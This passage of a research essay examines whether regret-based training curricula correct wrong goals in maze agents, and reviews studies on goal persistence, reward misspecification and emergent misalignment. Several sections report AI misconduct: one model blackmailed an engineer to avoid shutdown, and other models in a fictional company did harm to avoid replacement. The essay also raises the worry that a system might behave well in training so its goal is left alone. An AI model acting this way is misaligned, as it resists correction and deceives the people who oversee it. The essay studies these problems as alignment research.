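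The small scoring networks are good evidence that judging takes little extra computation for a system that already has a detailed model of the world. That may be enough for Soares's opponents, since it suggests that the ability to judge comes along with other capabilities. The analogy with proofs is weaker, because a proof checker has a fixed standard of correctness, while a system that learns its goal may have learned the wrong standard. A wrong standard, such as whether a mouse is in the corner, can also be very easy to check. Assuming the worst when in doubt helps only if the system notices its doubt, and an agent with a wrong goal may have none. A child who knows what it wants is judging by its own desires rather than someone else's.

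Millidge concedes that it isn't fully clear how to instil values in a partly model-free system, and that a system optimizing hard against a much weaker judge may find the judge's mistakes. Both concessions are about getting a system to act well on a good judgement, and the main objection concerns the same problem.

### Understanding a goal and adopting it

Ngo and colleagues argue that a highly capable system may understand what its developers wanted without adopting that goal, because the system does not choose its own goals. An optimization algorithm selects them for low training loss, with biases towards, for example, simple goals, and a goal can meet both criteria without being the one the developers wanted. The system could then use its understanding of their intent to pursue something else. Ngo and colleagues worry in particular that a sufficiently aware system would behave well in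 training so that people would trust it and leave its goal alone. Such a system would show few failures in training, so a curriculum would have almost nothing to correct.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, makes a similar point about what happens after training. A model that has wrongly learned that answers to logarithm problems usually start with a 2 will eventually notice that its calculations don't work, and will correct the habit to get what it wants. A model that has learned to be nice but also to make people psychologically dependent on it may notice this desire too, but whether it tries to remove the desire depends on what it already values. It could want to have the values its trainers intended, but only if they had first instilled that want. On this view, misunderstanding the trainers isn't the main obstacle.

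A defender can accept all of this and reply that training rewards what an agent does with its understanding. A mouse that reads the sign correctly and goes for the cheese anyway has as much regret as one that can't read. Ngo and colleagues themselves expect systems to learn goals that correlate consistently with reward, and agree that a wider range of tasks would remove many misleading correlations. If the tasks are varied enough, doing what the instruction means may be the only goal that is always rewarded. Ngo and colleagues add that some correlations could survive even then, for instance because so many tasks reward acquiring resources.

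A defender can also argue that understanding affects what a system learns from later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this with language models in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They first trained two copies of a small model on synthetic documents about a specification of their intended behaviour. The first copy's specification explained certain preferences about cheese by the value of affordability, and the second's explained the same preferences by pro-American values. Both copies then had identical training on examples of the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy favoured affordable items in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The examples fitted either value, and the earlier documents determined which one each copy learned.

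Li and colleagues also placed models in a fictional company, where the models discovered that they might be replaced and could do harm to prevent it. Reading about a specification and then training on examples of good behaviour reduced harmful actions from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in another, far more than either step alone. This supports Ngo and colleagues, because reading about the intended values was not enough to make the models act on them, but it also supports their critics, because the reading made the later training much more effective. In one model, the advantage of reading first disappeared with very large amounts of training on examples that included written reasoning, because harmful actions fell close to zero with or without the reading.

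*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence closer to training on failures. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 had sometimes taken harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate of harmful actions only from 22 to 15 percent. When the responses in the examples also reasoned about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations in which users asked for advice on their own ethical dilemmas worked as well on these tests and better on a broader assessment of the model's behaviour.

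So practice on the situations where a model fails can correct its behaviour there without improving it much elsewhere, which is a problem for the corrective argument. The benefit of including reasons supports the argument from understanding. But in most of these experiments the models imitated examples that researchers had prepared, whereas a failure-targeted curriculum supplies only levels and rewards and doesn't explain why one action is better than another. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that a model may memorize a document about its values without internalizing it.

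### Where the two sides part

Both sides accept that training on levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one can correct an agent's goal. They disagree about whether a curriculum will choose enough of these levels or mostly supply hard navigation problems.

Pessimists and optimists also disagree about wrong goals that survive training. A proxy goal may survive because pursuing it causes too little regret to matter in training, or because the program never reached the levels where it causes a lot. Pessimists expect the more skilled agent to earn a higher proxy return, while optimists expect the agent to pursue the proxy so much less often that this return falls.

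The remaining dispute is whether competence improves an agent's reading of intent, and whether the agent then acts on that reading. Millidge's reasons mostly support the first claim, which Ngo and colleagues can accept without giving up their own. The optimistic case also needs the second, because an agent could identify the right object every time someone asked and still walk to the other one.

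## Does the curriculum find the levels that expose a wrong goal?

Langosco and colleagues provided early evidence on how many distinguishing levels it takes to correct a goal. They trained a series of agents on CoinRun and varied how often the coin lay at a random place rather than at the right-hand end. They attributed a failure to lack of capability if the agent died or got stuck on an ordinary course, and to pursuit of the wrong goal if it missed a randomly placed coin but reached the end of the course. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training courses made pursuit of the wrong goal much rarer, and larger shares reduced it further.

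An agent running through a course will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so they also estimated how often an agent that could not see the coin would collect it. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the course missed it less often than that agent would have. They seem to have been somewhat drawn to the coin all along, which may help explain why so few examples were enough.

That experiment used a fixed mixture of courses, though, without a curriculum, and its smallest nonzero share was 2 percent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested shares as small as one level in 100,000 and compared domain randomization with curricula that choose levels by regret.

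### Three tasks with a known proxy goal

In every task, the agent is a mouse in a 13-by-13 grid where each square has a 25 percent chance of being a wall. The tasks differ in what earns the reward and in what usually accompanies it.

| Task | Reward | Proxy goal | Ordinary level | Distinguishing level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 for reaching the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese at a random place |
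| Cheese on a dish | 1 for reaching the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and chests | 1 for each chest opened | Collect keys for their own sake | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

In the dish task, reaching the cheese or the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that first reaches a dish placed away from the cheese earns nothing. The task adapts a maze by Langosco and colleagues, in which agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89 percent of the time. In that maze, colour was easier to learn than shape. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately created a similar bias by showing the mouse the maze as a stack of grids, with one grid for the cheese and six identical grids for the dish.

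In keys and chests, opening a chest uses a key, so the mouse can open at most three chests in either kind of level. The division into ordinary and distinguishing levels is only approximate. A mouse that hoards keys can lose some reward in an ordinary level if the keys are far apart, and it may lose nothing in a distinguishing level if all the keys are on the way to the chests.

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in the underlying distribution from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 as baselines. They trained agents with domain randomization, robust prioritized level replay and ACCEL, and tested all of them on distinguishing levels. They ran each curriculum with exact regret and again with an estimate, which was the highest return so far in a level minus the current agent's average return. Computing exact regret in keys and chests meant checking 21,600 possible orders of collection.

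Each setting had eight runs in the corner task, three in the dish task and five in keys and chests. A run lasted 200 million steps in the two cheese tasks and 400 million in keys and chests. Agents learned from the same number of steps under every method, but the curricula took about twice as long on the same hardware because their agents also played new levels without learning from them.

### How rare the exposing levels could be

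When few training levels were distinguishing, domain randomization produced clear goal misgeneralization. The mice did well on ordinary levels, but on distinguishing levels they earned a low true return and a high proxy return. In the corner task and in keys and chests, this lasted until about 10 percent of the training levels were distinguishing. In the dish task, 1 percent was enough to end it. The 2 percent that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule, since the corner task needed about five times as much.

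The curricula needed fewer levels that expose the wrong goal. In the corner task, all four combinations of curriculum and regret calculation led to the right goal when such levels had a share of 1 percent, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret did best and was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero, including one level in 100,000. Replay with estimated regret was generally the weakest curriculum, but ACCEL with estimated regret did worse in keys and chests.

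Each training cycle uses 256 mazes for 128 steps each, so a run of 200 million steps with domain randomization goes through about 1.6 million mazes. At one distinguishing maze in 100,000, only about 16 of them would be distinguishing. ACCEL samples about as many new mazes as domain randomization, so it would also encounter about 16. Replay samples two batches of new mazes for every batch it trains on, so it would encounter about 31. Replay was less robust than ACCEL despite encountering more of these mazes, so ACCEL's advantage must come from how it uses them.

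### How a few levels become many

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tracked what proportion of the levels each curriculum chose were distinguishing. This proportion was higher than in the underlying distribution in every case except keys and chests with estimated regret. The program found these levels using regret alone, as the corrective argument predicts.

The proportion also fell as distinguishing levels became rarer in the underlying distribution, and below some threshold each curriculum failed to correct the goal. Unlike the adversary in the theorem, replay cannot use such a level until the sampler produces one.

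ACCEL can make new levels by editing ones it has already found. In the main experiments, it made twelve small random edits to a level, which could change the walls or the mouse's starting square but not whether the cheese was in the corner. The edits therefore could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, or the reverse. Once the sampler has produced a maze with the cheese outside the corner, ACCEL can fill its buffer with variations on it.

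Other versions of ACCEL support this explanation. In one, the last edit always placed the cheese again, usually in the corner but at random with the same small probability as in the underlying distribution. Most copies of a distinguishing level then became ordinary, and the agents did worse than with the wall edits. With a version that made such edits only some of the time, the agents' performance was in between. In another version, the last edit could put the cheese anywhere. This filled the buffer with distinguishing levels and could prevent goal misgeneralization, even when the sampler never produced any distinguishing levels.

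So if a designer lets the program edit the right feature, the sampler doesn't need to produce levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. This supports the view that training on failures can correct a wrong goal, but the right feature was easy to choose here because the researchers had built the proxy themselves. A designer who hadn't thought of the corner as a possible goal might well leave the cheese off the list of features to edit.

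A curriculum can help even when training moves the cheese only a little. In another experiment, the distinguishing levels had the cheese within a small region around the top-left corner, while the test put it anywhere in the maze. The curricula increased the proportion of distinguishing levels, and in some cases the mice then found cheese anywhere in the maze. Domain randomization gave low returns whatever the size of the region.

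The researchers also varied how many grids showed the dish. With a single grid, the dish was no easier to learn than the cheese, and all methods, including domain randomization, were fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. Extra grids made domain randomization much more prone to the wrong goal but had little effect on the curricula, which still raised the proportion of distinguishing levels by about as much. Much of the problem in the dish task thus came from how the maze was presented to the mouse. The task isn't unrealistic, though, because a designer rarely knows which features of an environment will be easiest for a network to learn.

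### More practice or better practice

A simpler way to meet more distinguishing levels is to train for longer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in the dish task by extending domain randomization from 200 million steps to 1,500 million. When the share of distinguishing levels was 0.1 percent, the mice gradually stopped going for the dish. At smaller shares, the extra training helped less and less, and 1,500 million steps achieved less than most of the curricula had in 200 million.

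A rough count of the levels fits these results. Domain randomization succeeded with 200 million steps when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing, which comes to about 15,600 distinguishing levels. With 1,500 million steps, training includes about 11,700 of them at a share of 0.1 percent, but only about 1,200 at 0.01 percent. Much of a curriculum's effect may come from providing the same practice much sooner. When distinguishing levels are very rare, the delay without a curriculum is long enough to change the outcome.

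Average returns can also hide cheese positions where a mouse still fails. For one trained mouse from each setting of the corner task, the researchers kept the walls and starting square fixed and mapped the mouse's return with the cheese on each of 122 squares. Mice from the more advanced curricula, or from training with more distinguishing levels, generally succeeded on more squares. But some mice had blind spots, cheese positions where they did badly despite doing well with the cheese elsewhere. The maps record only the return, so a blind spot could mean that the mouse went to the corner or got lost on the way to the cheese. In either case, the training had not reached the ideal that the theorem assumes.

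### Why regret led to the goal in these mazes

In these mazes, levels that expose poor skill did not compete much with levels that expose a wrong goal for places in the buffer, but they would in harder environments.

One reason is that the discount factor was 0.999, so a mouse loses little reward by reaching the cheese late. Suppose the cheese is ten steps away. A mouse that takes the shortest path earns 0.991, and one that wanders and arrives on step 60 still earns 0.943, a regret of only about 0.05. A mouse that goes to an empty corner and stays there has a regret of 0.991, about twenty times as much. The only failure of skill that could produce as much regret as a wrong goal is not reaching the cheese within 128 steps, and the mice soon learned to avoid that in mazes of this size.

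The mouse also sees the whole maze in all three tasks, so it never faces the kind of look-alike levels that Beukman and colleagues used to show that learning can stall.

These conditions favour the corrective side. The experiments show that a curriculum can pick out a wrong goal when little else causes high regret. They don't show how well this would work for a robot that falls over in half of its training levels and has a wrong goal that matters in one level out of 10,000. The robot might have to learn to walk before the curriculum targeted its goal, and if training stopped before then, it would be more competent at pursuing the wrong goal, as pessimists expect.

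Keys and chests comes a little closer to this situation, because a wrong goal reduces the reward less there. If a mouse opens a chest 50 steps later because it gathered every key first, the chest loses only about 5 percent of its value. The mouse loses a lot only when the episode ends before it has opened the chests. ACCEL still corrected the goal when it used exact regret.

### When the regret estimate is wrong

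With estimated regret, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in the keys and chests environment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to the distinguishing levels having three chests instead of ten, which makes a high return hard to earn by chance. Without a high return to compare with, the estimate misses much of the regret, as it does in a maze where the mouse has never reached the cheese. The following numbers are invented to show the effect.

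| Level | Best possible return | Highest return so far | Current average return | True regret | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

The estimate ranks the level with ten keys lowest, when true regret would rank it highest. The program then trains the mouse on levels where keys are scarce and collecting them is usually right. ACCEL makes this worse because it copies levels, filling the buffer with variations on the wrong ones. Domain randomization doesn't estimate regret, so it keeps training on distinguishing levels as often as they come up.

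This may be the paper's most important negative result for the dispute about wrong goals. The reward was correct and the curriculum still targeted estimated failures, but the training corrected the goal less than ordinary random sampling did. The estimate was also least reliable where the mouse had the most to learn about its goal.

The problem also occurs outside grid worlds. *TRACED* (2025) and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) both point out that exact regret is unavailable in complex environments. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) examined the two most common substitutes in *No Regrets*. One compares the highest return so far with the return the agent predicts, and the other averages the cases where the outcome was better than the agent predicted. The researchers used a simulated robot that navigates to a target using laser range readings.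 After training it with prioritized level replay, they collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those it never solved to those it always solved.

Neither substitute was very good at identifying levels the robot could solve only sometimes. The one based on the highest return rose slightly with the robot's success rate, so it tended to favour levels the robot had already mastered. The other was so noisy that mastered levels often scored as high as useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the robot predicted its returns poorly because it saw so little of its surroundings. The estimate in Abdel Sadek's mouse tasks avoided that problem because it used actual average returns instead of predictions. True regret worked well where Rutherford and colleagues could compute it, which agrees with the results for exact regret in the mouse tasks.

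To fix this, they replaced regret with a score they call learnability. A level that the agent solves at rate p has learnability p(1 − p), which is highest when the agent solves it half the time. Choosing levels by this score produced better agents than domain randomization, replay or ACCEL in four environments. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses the same score.

But learnability could be a poor guide to wrong goals. In a level where success earns a reward of about 1, true regret is about 1 − p, where p is the agent's success rate.

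| How often the mouse reaches the cheese | Approximate regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| 5 percent of the time | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| Half the time | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always | 0 | 0 |

If the mouse always goes to the empty corner, that level has the highest possible regret but no learnability, so a curriculum based on learnability would pass it over. Once the mouse sometimes reaches the cheese, perhaps by crossing it accidentally, the level's learnability rises and the curriculum could start choosing it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think that learnability might reduce goal misgeneralization if it leads to more training on distinguishing levels, but they note that nobody had studied this. If learnability doesn't reduce it, researchers who choose the score that produces the most skilful agents may be choosing one that is slow to correct a firmly established wrong goal. This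 would be a more specific version of the pessimists' worry, about the choice of score rather than training on failures in general.

Better estimates of regret may also be possible. Mead and colleagues propose maximised negative advantage, which identifies challenging levels better than the usual substitutes for regret. Combined with a new way of generating levels, it consistently outperformed existing methods, especially in larger environments. Keys and chests would be a good place to test it on wrong goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a separate agent to estimate the best return, or using a network's predictions of future reward.

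They also tried the most literal form of training on failures, choosing the levels with the lowest return instead of the highest regret, using replay and two versions of ACCEL. This improved neither the goal nor the skill. In the corner task, the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80 percent of the levels in the buffer, for most of the shares of distinguishing levels they tested. The sampler produces such mazes only about 18 percent of the time when the cheese is in the corner, and about 7 percent when it is elsewhere. As distinguishing levels became more common, the unsolvable part of the buffer shrank to about half. The mice did badly even on ordinary levels, probably because they hardly ever received a reward to learn from.

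### Whether the curricula made mice better at the wrong goal

Apart from the failures in keys and chests, these results suggest that the curricula correct a wrong goal whenever training includes some distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also scored the trained mice on the proxy goal in distinguishing levels. Where a curriculum had corrected the goal, the mice earned more true return and less proxy return. If these curricula had only improved navigation, proxy return should have stayed high or risen.

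But the experiments left little room for greater skill to do harm. In the two cheese tasks, every method came close to the maximum possible score on ordinary levels, whatever the share of distinguishing levels in training. That maximum is about 0.82 rather than 1 in the corner task, because about 18 percent of the ordinary mazes are unsolvable. A mouse trained with domain randomization could already find its way to a corner about as well as the mazes allowed, so a curriculum could hardly improve it.

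In the earlier formula, the proxy rate is the choice rate times competence, so when competence is already high, more skill can raise the proxy rate only slightly. Suppose a mouse reaches its chosen goal in 98 percent of the mazes where it can be reached. Perfect skill would raise its proxy rate by about 2 percent, and a fall in its choice rate from 0.9 to 0.88 would cancel that increase. An effect of that size would be hard to detect with three to eight runs per setting. The fall in proxy return is therefore good evidence that the mice chose the proxy less often, but we can't infer from it what would have happened if their skill had also grown a lot.

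The proxy score also has limits. In the distinguishing levels of the corner task, the program can place walls on the top-left square, so about a quarter of the test mazes have a wall in the corner itself, and in some others walls cut the corner off. A mouse that always headed for the corner could therefore reach it in only about 60 percent of the mazes. In keys and chests, the researchers could not easily define a proxy goal, so they reported the average number of keys a mouse was carrying. More than three suggests hoarding, since there are at most three chests to open. But a mouse that navigates better also picks up keys faster, so it is hard to tell a stronger preference for keys from greater skill at collecting them.

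The runs with no distinguishing levels are the closest existing test of whether training on failures makes agents better at pursuing the wrong goal. In the two cheese tasks, the sampler always put the cheese in the corner or on the dish, and the edits in the main version of ACCEL never separated them, so nothing in training could favour the cheese over the proxy. Any regret found during training must have come from poor navigation, so the curriculum could improve only skill. Keys and chests is a less clear test, because hoarding keys lowers the agent's return in some of its ordinary levels.

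These runs had no distinguishing levels for the curricula to multiply, and the curricula did not prevent goal misgeneralization. The mice still did well on ordinary levels and remained skilled enough to pursue the proxy in distinguishing levels. This confirms that choosing levels by regret gives no protection when the training cannot expose the wrong goal. If curricula also made mice more competent at pursuing the wrong goal, mice trained with a curriculum would earn a higher proxy return than mice trained with domain randomization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues discuss the overall trend in proxy return but do not make this comparison for the runs without distinguishing levels.

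Even a finding of no difference there would be weak evidence against the worry. The test mazes had the same size and wall density as the training mazes, and domain randomization had already taught the mice to handle those. In other experiments, the large gains in competence from replay and ACCEL came in much bigger or unfamiliar mazes, so any extra skill at reaching an empty corner would be most likely to show in mazes like those.

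## What happens to a wrong goal that survives training?

A failure-targeted curriculum can leave a wrong goal in place if it never reaches the levels that expose the goal, or if training stops too early. The goal might still fade as training continues or covers more tasks. If it doesn't, the agent might get better at pursuing it.

More of the same training helps only to the extent that the wrong goal still lowers the agent's return. In the dish task, a longer run of domain randomization gradually removed the preference for the dish when one level in 1,000 was distinguishing, but did much less when such levels were rarer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues connect this to their theorem about ordinary training, which allows a proxy goal to survive when the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the error ε that training leaves. Longer training should reduce ε, but ε may have to become very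 small. With their discount factor of 0.999, a mouse that wastes one step on the way to the cheese loses about 0.001 of its return. If one maze in 100,000 is distinguishing, always ignoring the cheese in those mazes lowers the average return by at most 0.00001, about as much as wasting one step in every hundred mazes. Ordinary training therefore puts little pressure on the goal until the mouse wastes almost no steps.

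### Goals that outlast a change of task

Broader training might do better than longer training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines what happens to a goal when training moves on to a different one. Agents learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in mazes of 8 by 8 squares. Twelve agents trained on one object each, then 96 copies of them trained on a second object (sometimes the same one again), for a total of 108 agents. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

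Brown and Young then put the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one they reached first, if either. They tested all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, including colours and shapes that had never appeared in training, with 100 episodes for each pair. To check that the choices were coherent, they gave each object a score for each agent and predicted that the agent would prefer the higher-scoring object. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preference in 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties, so the agents chose fairly consistently even when the objects were unfamiliar.

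Agents trained in two stages generally kept their early goals. One that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross learned to value crosses, but it kept a strong preference for blue objects and for diamonds. Agents trained on more distinct colours and shapes pursued more kinds of object, so in these mazes broader training tended to add goals rather than replace them.

### How an established value inhibits a new one

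When the two training objects shared a feature, the agents learned less about the second object's new feature. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more strongly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. This is striking because the cross was the easiest feature for these networks to learn.

Brown and Young explain the effect with a small mathematical model of how preferences develop. In a simplified version, an object's value is the sum of a weight for its colour and a weight for its shape. Training on an object raises both weights equally until their sum reaches a target, here set to 1. If the current weights are a and b, training adds

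(1 − a − b)/2

to each of them. All weights start at 0 in the following examples.

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

After training on the red diamond, the agent already gives the red cross a value of 0.5 because it is red. Only the other 0.5 is left to learn, and half of that goes to red, so the cross shape ends up with 0.25 instead of 0.5. Given a later choice between a blue diamond and a blue cross, the agent would favour the diamond, even though it was trained on a cross more recently. With the feature strengths that Brown and Young fitted to their agents, the cross shape would reach about 0.25 rather than 0.67, so the effect doesn't depend on treating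 all features as equally easy to learn.

The model also explains why the order of training matters only when the objects share a feature. If they have nothing in common, the agent still has everything to learn about the new object, and either order gives the same weights. Brown and Young found strong order effects for individual features, but these accounted for little of the overall variation in preferences. Their full model had an average prediction error of 0.151, and a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, at 0.153. A version that used only the last stage did much worse, at 0.204. Random guessing gives 0.368. Early training therefore had a considerable effect on an agent's preferences, but its place in the order usually had much less.

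A proxy goal can survive a curriculum if it keeps earning full reward. Suppose training begins with easy mazes that all have the cheese in the corner, and the mouse learns to value the corner. More mazes of this kind will teach it little about cheese, however varied their walls, because it already earns the full reward. It also has no regret on them, so a regret-based curriculum would not favor them. Brown and Young saw something similar. Agents often did worse just after the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but some showed no drop because the new object had a feature they already pursued. This is an argument for including mazes with the cheese elsewhere from the start, rather than waiting until the mouse can navigate.

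### Whether the old goal had to compete

These results leave open whether a curriculum would remove a wrong goal once it found distinguishing levels. Brown and Young's analysis of persistence covered only agents that trained with a single object in each maze. An agent learning to reach the red cross never met a blue diamond, so a remaining preference for blue diamonds didn't reduce its reward. But the corner is present in every maze, and in a distinguishing level a mouse that goes there and stays misses the reward.

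In Brown and Young's model, when a maze contains both the goal and a distractor, an object that earns nothing, training raises the value of the goal's features and lowers the value of the distractor's. The decrease is proportional to the product of the rate at which the agent chooses the goal, the rate at which it chooses the distractor, and a factor that grows slowly as the agent chooses the goal less often. With the value that Brown and Young fitted for this factor's one parameter, the decrease is about six times smaller for an agent that chooses the goal 1 percent of the time and the distractor 98 percent than for one that chooses the two almost equally often. In this model, a firmly established wrong goal therefore fades slowly at first and then faster.

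The mouse experiments give some reason to think a curriculum can overcome the slow start. When one maze in 100,000 was distinguishing, the random sampler behind ACCEL would have needed about 12.8 million training steps on average to produce one. That is more than four times the length of a stage in Brown and Young's experiments, and the mice spent those steps on mazes where seeking the corner worked. ACCEL with exact regret still led to the right goal. The comparison is rough because the mazes and networks were different and nobody checked how firmly the mice had settled on the corner before the first distinguishing maze appeared.

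Brown and Young also used only one type of network and one learning algorithm, and trained each agent once. They suggest that far longer training might weaken the influence of early values. Their results are evidence that a goal can survive training that never opposes it, but weaker evidence that such a goal is hard to remove.

### A proxy that becomes less reliable

Training can also discourage a proxy only weakly. In the maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents kept using location as a guide even when the cheese's position varied within a fairly large region at the upper right, so going to the exact corner often failed.

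One explanation is that training refined the proxy instead of replacing it. An agent could head for the upper right and then look for cheese, which would work well in every training maze but fail when the cheese was at the lower left. Its wrong goal would have become more complicated and more useful in training. A designer who saw the agent find cheese all over the upper right might conclude that it was simply looking for cheese.

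This experiment compared agents trained separately on regions of different sizes, so it doesn't show what would happen if an agent had already learned to go to the corner and the region grew during training. Brown and Young's results suggest that such an agent might keep the habit for longer, because most of the new mazes would still reward going to roughly the right place.

In CoinRun, fully randomizing the coin's position in just 2 percent of levels greatly improved the agent's goal, so how far the unusual levels depart from the proxy may matter more than how many there are. A curriculum that makes small edits to existing levels could move the cheese a few squares at a time and, for a while, produce only levels that refine the proxy.

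### Wrong behaviour that depends on a cue

Evidence from language models suggests that training can remove unwanted behaviour in most situations but leave it in a few. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing code with security flaws, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects too, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three common remedies: mixing the bad examples with harmless ones, training on harmless examples afterwards, and giving the bad examples a prompt that makes the behaviour seem acceptable.

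All three worked well on standard test questions. But when the researchers changed the questions to resemble the bad training data, some of the misbehaviour came back. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code examples and 80 percent ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time when the instructions asked for a code-like format. Without that instruction, the rate stayed below 0.4 percent, even for models trained on a mixture that was 90 percent insecure code.

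Training on harmless examples afterwards removed more of the misbehaviour. After 10,000 harmless conversations, a model that had first trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the code-like format, 0.41 percent of its answers were misaligned, which is still low but about ten times the rate without that format. Dubiński and colleagues note that the remedies reduce misbehaviour overall and may be worth using, as long as developers don't treat a clean result on standard tests as proof that the misbehaviour is gone.

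The analogy with a maze agent is limited because these models learned to misbehave from bad examples, whereas the mouse learns its wrong goal under a correct reward. In the mixed training, insecure code was also exactly what the examples taught the model to write for coding tasks. The results are more relevant to how well later correction spreads. Training on ordinary conversations corrected behaviour in ordinary conversation but did less for prompts that looked like coding tasks. A maze agent could similarly lose its preference for the corner in most layouts but keep it in a few, which is one possible cause of the blind spots that remained in some mice after regret-based training.

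Reinforcement learning may leave less misalignment behind than training on prepared examples, because the agent learns from its own actions. Dubiński and colleagues tested something close to this by training GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they later used the same prompt with unrelated questions, a model trained on its own answers was misaligned about 12 percent of the time, compared with about 22 percent for one trained on another model's answers. However, in a similar experiment, learning from its own answers substantially helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

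### Greater skill at a wrong objective

Pessimists also claim that if a wrong goal survives training, the agent pursues it more effectively as its skill grows. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran the classic experiments on this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They built nine flawed rewards, which they called proxy rewards, for four simulated tasks (controlling traffic, responding to COVID, playing the Atari game Riverraid and giving insulin to a diabetic patient). They trained agents of varying capability on these proxy rewards and scored them separately on a true reward that captured what the designer wanted.

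The main measure of capability was the size of the agent's neural network, which varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task. Larger networks often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. True reward fell for five of the nine flawed rewards, and for four of those it fell abruptly and the agent's behavior visibly changed.

In one traffic task, cars controlled by the agent had to merge onto a highway. The designer wanted short average commutes, but the reward measured average speed. Agents with small networks merged their cars, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so the cars on the highway, which far outnumbered them, never had to brake. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute, because the cars on the ramp stayed there. Pan and colleagues trained 23 agents of different sizes on this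 reward and judged 7 of them problematic, not counting any whose behaviour was ambiguous.

In the COVID task, the agent set the level of social distancing rules, and its reward covered health and the economy but left out political cost. Agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low. But they also imposed strict rules when the public could see little sign of disease, which Pan and colleagues counted as a political cost. They judged 6 of the 13 agents in this task problematic.

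The insulin task shows that a highly competent agent can still do badly by another standard. Agents with larger networks did better at reducing the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but they used more insulin. Pan and colleagues took the true goal to be the lowest expected cost for a patient with little money, and assumed $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. At those prices, preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units, and the larger networks' extra insulin cost more than it saved.

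Other kinds of capability had less uniform effects. In Riverraid, with a reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training at first raised both the proxy and true rewards, then raised the proxy reward while lowering the true one. When the traffic agent could control its acceleration more precisely, its true reward fell but its proxy reward stayed about the same, so the added harm did not come from greater competence at the wrong goal.

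Getting better at a wrong goal sometimes also improved performance on the right one. Pan and colleagues trained Riverraid agents to stay alive while shooting as little as possible, then measured their ordinary game score. Larger networks generally flew better and survived longer, and they collected more points by passing checkpoints. A wrong goal can remain fairly harmless as skill grows if it requires many of the same achievements as the true goal. But a strong positive correlation between the proxy and true rewards did not guarantee this, since true reward fell in several tasks that had one.

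### What changes when the reward is correct

Pan and colleagues trained their agents on a wrong reward, while the dispute about failure-targeted curricula concerns agents trained on a correct one. Their work therefore shows what greater competence can do when an agent's wrong objective doesn't change, but not whether a curriculum would leave an agent with a wrong objective.

The source of the skill is also different. The traffic agent got better at raising average speed because training rewarded it for that. A mouse with a residual preference for the corner is never rewarded for reaching an empty one, so it gets better at this only by learning skills that also help it reach the cheese, such as finding its way around walls. The Riverraid run with longer training suggests that this improvement has a limit. Both rewards probably rose at first because the agent was learning things that served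 both, such as how to stay alive. Later it learned things that served only the proxy reward. With a correct reward, later training should favour the true goal instead, and the mouse's skill at reaching the corner would level off once it had learned the skills that both goals require. In a maze, the two goals require nearly all the same skills, but more complicated goals may have much less in common.

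### Whether larger models pursue goals more consistently

The pessimists' claim also assumes that more capable systems pursue their goals more steadily. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by running the same model on the same task many times and dividing its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is error that repeats from run to run, as when a mouse always goes to the same wrong corner, while variance is error that changes, as when the mouse ends up somewhere different each time. A model with a stable wrong goal should show mostly bias.

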